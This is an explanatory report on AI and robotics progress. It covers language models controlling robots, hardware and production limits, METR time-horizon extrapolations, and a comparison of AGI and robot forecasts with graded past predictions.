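These experiments use the model as part of a policy, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested reasoning more directly by letting different language models control the same robots. The average score across the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

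When the language models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks, even with camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. They did much better when a VLA suggested each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview fell further below the VLA's performance than two older Claude models did, because it overruled the VLA too often.

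The benefit of a better language model was clearer on three tasks that the VLA never completed by itself. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. A good general-purpose model can therefore help with tasks that a robot's training didn't prepare it for, even if it hinders the robot on tasks it can already do.

More reasoning time made little difference in most tests. Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent with a much simpler aid, a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to identify an object and find its distance. The model's main problem on these tasks seems to have been locating things precisely rather than working out what to do.

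Speed is another obstacle. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models produced one every few seconds, even without extended reasoning. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands so that the delay wouldn't matter, but no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. A fast policy can take over the balancing, as it does in most humanoids, but someone has to train it first.

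The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a similar pattern when language models write code to control robots. Software that generates several solutions at once and reuses functions from successful attempts closes some of the gap. Such improvements may come quickly because they don't require a new robot.

A fair test of whether software progress carries over to robots would put each new generation of language model into the same robot system without adding robot data. If the robot then succeeded more often at tasks that need careful control of force, such as closing a zip or loosening a tight lid, that would be strong evidence that general progress in AI improves physical skill. If it improved only at finding objects and ordering the steps of a chore, people would still have to collect data on physical contact separately.

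### Does hardware set the pace?

A software update can reach every robot overnight, but somebody has to build each new hand. The most common robot hand is still the gripper with two parallel fingers, which dates from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. *EgoScale*, whose results are otherwise encouraging, also lists the limited abilities of today's robot hands as one obstacle.

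Wear also makes data more expensive. If a hand lasted 1,000 hours, an invented figure, a robot running around the clock would need a new one about every six weeks. Collecting 100,000 years of data with one hand per robot would wear out almost 900,000 hands.

Robots are also unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as computing. Engineers can keep making the parts of a chip smaller, but a robot that lifts a box still needs motors strong enough to lift it. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks thinks today's robots may be about four times as large as necessary, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now.

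Physical trials can also hurt people or damage property. In *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, Edwards (2025) reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots. In Berman and colleagues' trials with a four-legged robot, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging towards the glass, but people stopped it in time.

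Researchers can separate the limits of hardware from those of software by having a person control the same robot. In RoboDojo's physical tests, human operators succeeded every time and the best policy usually failed, so better software could in principle close the whole gap. Operators usually get little or no touch feedback, as Brooks himself notes, so the result also suggests that robots can do many useful tasks without human-like fingertips.

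The comparison is less informative about tasks too delicate for remote control, because a benchmark's designers are unlikely to include tasks their own operators can't do. It also doesn't show how long the hands would last or whether anyone could afford the robot.

If policies approach the success rate of human operators over the next few years without changes to the robots, software will have been the main limit on those tasks. If they reach that level and then stall on tasks that operators can't do either, such as picking up a single match, faster progress will depend on better hands and touch sensors.

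## How well can the pace of progress be forecast?

The easiest way to forecast progress is to measure past growth and assume it will continue at the same rate. METR's time horizons make this possible for AI systems that write software. Forecasts about robots depend more on judgement and on factories' capacity to build them.

### From two working days to a month

In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours, or about two working days. A working month is about 167 hours. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ days, the time it needs to grow from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is

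$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{H_1}{H_0}.$$

Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. METR's January data gave doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, depending on whether the series starts in 2024, 2023 or 2019. At those rates, 3.4 doublings take about 10, 15 or 22 months. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks between January 2027 and January 2028.

A one-year range is too narrow because the starting point is also uncertain. METR's measured interval for the model is 8.5 to 55 hours.

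| Time horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

The forecast dates now run from August 2026 to July 2028. The earliest has passed, but METR's January tasks are too short to show whether that forecast was right.

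An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date by the same amount for any goal. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year at 131 days per doubling. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for more distant goals. For a goal of one working month, the fastest and slowest rates give dates one year apart. For a working year of 2,000 hours, they give 20 and 45 months, a difference of about two years.

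Requiring a higher success rate also pushes the dates back. At 80 per cent success, the model's time horizon is three to four hours, so it must double more than five times to reach a working month. That takes between 16 months and about three years.

An earlier extrapolation underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR reported a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. That trend predicted a time horizon of about three hours for the best model 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is nearly three times as long as predicted.

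The METR team had noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. A doubling time of 89 days would have given about 18 hours, close to the measured value. But METR calculated that doubling time in January 2026, partly from models released after March 2025, so forecasters could not have used it then. Forecasters have to choose between a long data series, which may be out of date, and a short one, which may reflect chance.

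### What a trend line leaves out

A trend can also slow because one of the inputs driving it runs out. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Time horizons have recently doubled faster than that. The difference must come from better methods, or from companies giving a larger share of their chips to whatever works best.

Progress could slow down without any warning in the earlier data, because a laboratory can't use more than 100 per cent of its computing power for reinforcement learning. As an invented example, suppose that share starts at 5 per cent and quadruples every year, to 20 and then 80 per cent, while the laboratory's total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used for reinforcement learning then grows 13-fold a year for two years. In the third year it can grow only about fourfold, because the share can rise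 only from 80 to 100 per cent, and after that it can grow only 3.3-fold a year.

The supply of chips depends in turn on factories, data centres and electricity. A limited power supply, for example, could lengthen the doubling time for the number of working chips from seven months to twelve. Forecasters can predict some of these limits from chip orders and applications for grid connections, which companies have to make long before they train a model, but not from a chart of benchmark scores.

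Companies may also decide to pause development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks over safety concerns. At a doubling time of 131 days, a two-week pause would lower the time horizon on any later date by about 7 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. A six-month pause would lower it by about 60 per cent. Forecasters cannot estimate the likelihood of such a pause from past trends, because the decision depends on accidents, competitors and governments.

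Withholding a release distorts the public record of progress more than it slows the technology. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. A chart of public models leaves out the withheld model, although the company has it and may be using it for research. When the next version comes out, the chart may show a sudden jump for progress made over a longer period.

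### The date depends on the event

Many forecasts are about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Predicted arrival dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI.

The October 2026 *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) points out that the prediction has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could grade it a year later. This is unusual for the report, which grades its predictions every year. Of the ten from 2025, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

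AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the update's authors, moved his median forecast, the date he considers equally likely to be too early or too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update.

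The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a very demanding standard. The AI system must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

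| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Experts, same panel | The same | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, same panel | AGI by the strict definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
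| Experts, same panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 differ because they are dates for different events, as well as because the forecasters disagree. Experts and superforecasters on the panel differ by two or three years about the same event, but the experts' dates for eight-hour software tasks and for AGI are 20 years apart.

The panel's AGI dates also assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, a condition that headlines tend to omit. The experts' median answers give an 80 per cent chance that it will and, if it does, even odds that it arrives by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40 per cent. It is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional median is somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two median answers may come from different experts.

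The question is when more than half the panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a test that nobody has designed, but the panellists may not agree until some time after AGI arrives. Readers can also mistake a prediction of what the panel will say for the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the report that introduced the panel after the forum writer titotal and others found an error of this kind.

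Forecasters disagree even when the event is precisely defined. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. If the experts' median forecast is mid-2030, they expect a doubling about every 21 months, while the superforecasters expect one about every 11 months. METR has measured doubling times of between 3 and 6.5 months. Either the panel expects a sharp slowdown, or many panellists didn't work out what the trend implies.

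Forecasters who share a model can also disagree. Those at AI Futures Project give different dates for the automated coder, and the organization says that their biggest difference outside the model is probably "a pure vibes-level difference". One feels that the progress of coding agents will lead to an automated coder by 2027 or 2028, and another feels that it will take longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

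The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that AI systems would reach a 50 per cent time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026. This prediction applies only to software tasks that need few new ideas and that a program can check easily. For 90 per cent reliability on the same kind of task, it predicted a time horizon of hours or days. Someone could quote either figure to describe the state of AI in December 2026.

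News reports often give the earliest date that anyone considers possible. The headline claim of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, is that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Someone who gives this a 5 per cent chance and expects superintelligent AI around 2045 could agree. Without a probability, readers can't tell whether a date is for the most likely outcome or a remote danger.

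Most of these definitions leave out physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in Asterisk, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses a definition that includes it. Her "self-sufficient AI" would run factories, mines, chip plants and the robots in them, and would keep growing without any human labour. The sceptic in the debate gives a median forecast of 50 years from now. AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard long before that, because the standard doesn't require physical work such as replacing a pump.

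### Robots built and work done

Robot makers have set much earlier dates. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots could be cleaning rooms in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026). The company is developing Unitree Rehearsal, a system in which robots are meant to write their own code and simulations while people give feedback and assess the results. Elon Musk says Tesla could be building about 20,000 Optimus robots a week by 2027.

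Unitree's target is for what a robot can do, while Tesla's is for how many robots it produces, so a company could meet one kind of target without meeting the other. Musk acknowledges that Optimus has trouble completing varied tasks independently and that its engineers are still working on its safety and reliability.

Twenty thousand robots a week would be about a million a year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that all the world's manufacturers together built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They find that the scarcest parts are *reducers*, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind and four of another, and the world produces about three million and two million of these a year. If robot makers bought them all, the limit would be

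$$\min\left(\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6},\ \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4}\right) = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}.$$

Tesla's target is twice that. Optimus may also need more of these parts than the simple humanoid in the calculation, because each of its hands has about 50 actuators. The report estimates that if the whole industry built hands like that, the need for reducers could triple or more, which would lower the limit to about 170,000.

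Suppliers can expand, though. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. On these estimates, Tesla alone would have to reach a rate in 2027 that the whole industry might reach two or three years later. Making 20,000 robots in a single week would be easier than keeping up that rate for a year.

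Extending the recent trend, in which production of humanoids has doubled every six months, gives a far higher number of about 75 million built in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this figure because the trend starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If the doubling time were nine months instead of six, the figure would be about 4 million. The range is therefore almost 20-fold, whereas the same arithmetic gave a range of two years for software.

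For what robots will be able to do, there are mainly the estimates of volunteers. On Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, these were the median dates in the latest available versions of each question:

| Event | Median date | Forecasters | Forecast as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's humanoid on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | 161 | October 2025 |
| Robots assemble IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 | October 2026 |
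| Robots build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 | October 2026 |
| A reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | 53 | October 2025 |
| Robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | October 2026 |

The last two rows are odd together, since one would expect robots to do housework long before they can build a house. The household forecast is a year older, so rising expectations may be part of the explanation. However, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030 in June 2026, six months later than it had been in October. Only 19 people had answered by then, though, so a few newcomers could easily have moved the median.

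The household forecast is also very uncertain, with Metaculus giving a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Unitree's promised date of 2027 is well before that range, but the company may be describing something easier. Tidying one prepared room for a video would count as "cleaning rooms", while a reliable household robot has to cope with homes it has never seen. Even the easier version looks ambitious for a humanoid, since no policy completed any of the five tasks on Unitree's G1 in the RoboColosseum tests.

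The prediction market Manifold has a similar question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030. In December 2025, traders put the chance at 49 per cent, down from 67 per cent in January. They were more optimistic than the Metaculus forecasters, whose median date was more than two and a half years after the market's deadline. This may be partly because the market requires only one robot, anywhere in the world, with credible documentation.

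The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers robots that cost less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The estimated probability rose from about 45 per cent in October 2025 to 74 per cent in July 2026. Forecasters can consistently believe that such a robot will soon be on sale and that it won't be reliable for years, because a robot that can learn a task from video may still fail at it often.

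Some forecasting questions combine how many robots are built with what they can do, which makes the answers hard to interpret. Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* requires only 1,000 identical robots by the end of 2027, but its fine print adds that they must work autonomously, without people controlling them. Forecasters gave it a 10 per cent chance in June 2025 and 18 per cent in October. The low figures probably reflect doubts about autonomy more than about Tesla's ability to build 1,000 machines, but the forecast can't confirm this because it covers both.

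Sales forecasts have the opposite gap. In October 2025, the estimate in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.5 million household humanoids sold before 2031. A year earlier, 17 forecasters had a median of 4.7 million, with a 50% chance that the total would be between 1.6 and 11.3 million. Even if every robot went to a household, production would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year from 16,000 in 2025 to reach 3.5 million. That growth is possible according to Denain and Rivière's figures, but they don't show whether people would want so many robots for housework.

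Robots already sold to customers may still depend on people. When 1X's NEO can't do a chore, its owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely. NEO is also slow, taking about two minutes to fold a sweater and five to load three dishes, according to Sacra's investor research report *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. Most industrial robots also depend on people's instructions. Epoch AI excluded the large majority of those in use today from its survey of autonomous robots because they follow fixed scripts or a remote operator.

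A better measure would count the work that robots do without help. With $N$ robots that each run for $h$ hours a day at a fraction $s$ of human speed, and do a share $u$ of their work unaided, the amount in human working hours per day is

$$W = N \times h \times s \times u.$$

A larger fleet of robots can replace less human work than a smaller one. For example, 10,000 warehouse robots that run 16 hours a day at half human speed and do 95 per cent of the work unaided replace 76,000 hours of human work a day. If 100,000 household robots run two hours a day at a quarter of human speed and need an operator for 70 per cent of the work, they replace 15,000 hours a day, about a fifth as much.

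Forecasts of jobs lost to robots depend on both how many robots there will be and what they can do. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes professional forecasters on the future of manual jobs in America. One calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy and use a lot of power. Another, Rivière, remarks, "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." At one robot per job, replacing seven million workers would take more than two years of production even at 3 million robots a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable for 2030. Rivière also wrote several of the Metaculus questions above, so the production estimates and the crowd forecasts are less independent than they look.

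### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasts of AI progress have often been overconfident. The perceptron, an early neural network funded by the US Navy, learned to distinguish simple patterns. In July 1958, The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but sixty years later robots still fail at most household chores.

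Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for robots. In April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Cars could already drive themselves in demonstrations, but handling the rare situations that demonstrations leave out took many more years of work. Musk has also been early about Optimus. In 2022, he said people could probably buy one "within three to five years", according to Fortune (2025), but the Metaculus median for sales to American consumers is about two years after that period ends.

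*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website published as AI Forecast Ledger, grades well-known public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and four of those had failed. The failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The successful one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

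The website chooses the loudest predictions, so its failure rate of four in five does not show how often forecasters are wrong in general. Grading predictions as pass or fail also hides how close they came. The prediction about code missed its deadline, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. The prediction about radiologists was further off, as they are still working five years after its deadline.

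### Forecasts that came too late

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded 18 months of predictions, including those he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
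| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test (Todd's own) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon (most panellists) | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

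Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can take as much improvement as one from 10 to 20.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI achieved this in July 2025. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each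 carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. The panel described by Murphy and colleagues was more optimistic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that confirming the proof could take several years. If the proof holds, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

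One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 cases. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these aren't independent, because progress in reasoning models raised the scores in mathematics and coding at the same time. The 18 months that Todd graded were also a period of fast progress, so anyone who had expected a slowdown was bound to look bad.

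Todd found the leaders of AI companies only a little too optimistic, and thinks it would have been sensible to read their "six months" as six to 18 months. The aggressive *AI 2027* scenario has also been fairly accurate. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about two thirds of the pace they had described. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. A step that the scenario places two years ahead would take three years at two thirds of the pace, and between 27 and 34 months at 70 to 90 per cent.

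The website that found four failures in five seems to contradict this verdict because the two collections contain different kinds of forecast. Most of Todd's examples are test scores, while most of the website's failures are about AI taking over jobs. Success on a benchmark takes one good result under fixed conditions, but doing a job also requires reliability, customers, permission from regulators and somebody to answer for mistakes. Todd agrees that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Revenue is an exception, since it depends on customers but still grew faster than the superforecasters expected.

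Forecasts about robots could prove too pessimistic or too optimistic. Robots' scores on a benchmark may jump as soon as developers focus on it, as happened with LIBERO-PRO, while household robots may develop more slowly, as self-driving cars did. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI concedes the error but maintains that its doubts about putting the robots to use may still prove right.

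Brooks, who has published dated predictions since 2018 and grades them every January, expects slow progress. He points out that technologies such as electricity, air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the economy. Humanoid robots have hardly begun that kind of use, since most of the 16,000 built in 2025 went to buyers who didn't need them to do any work.
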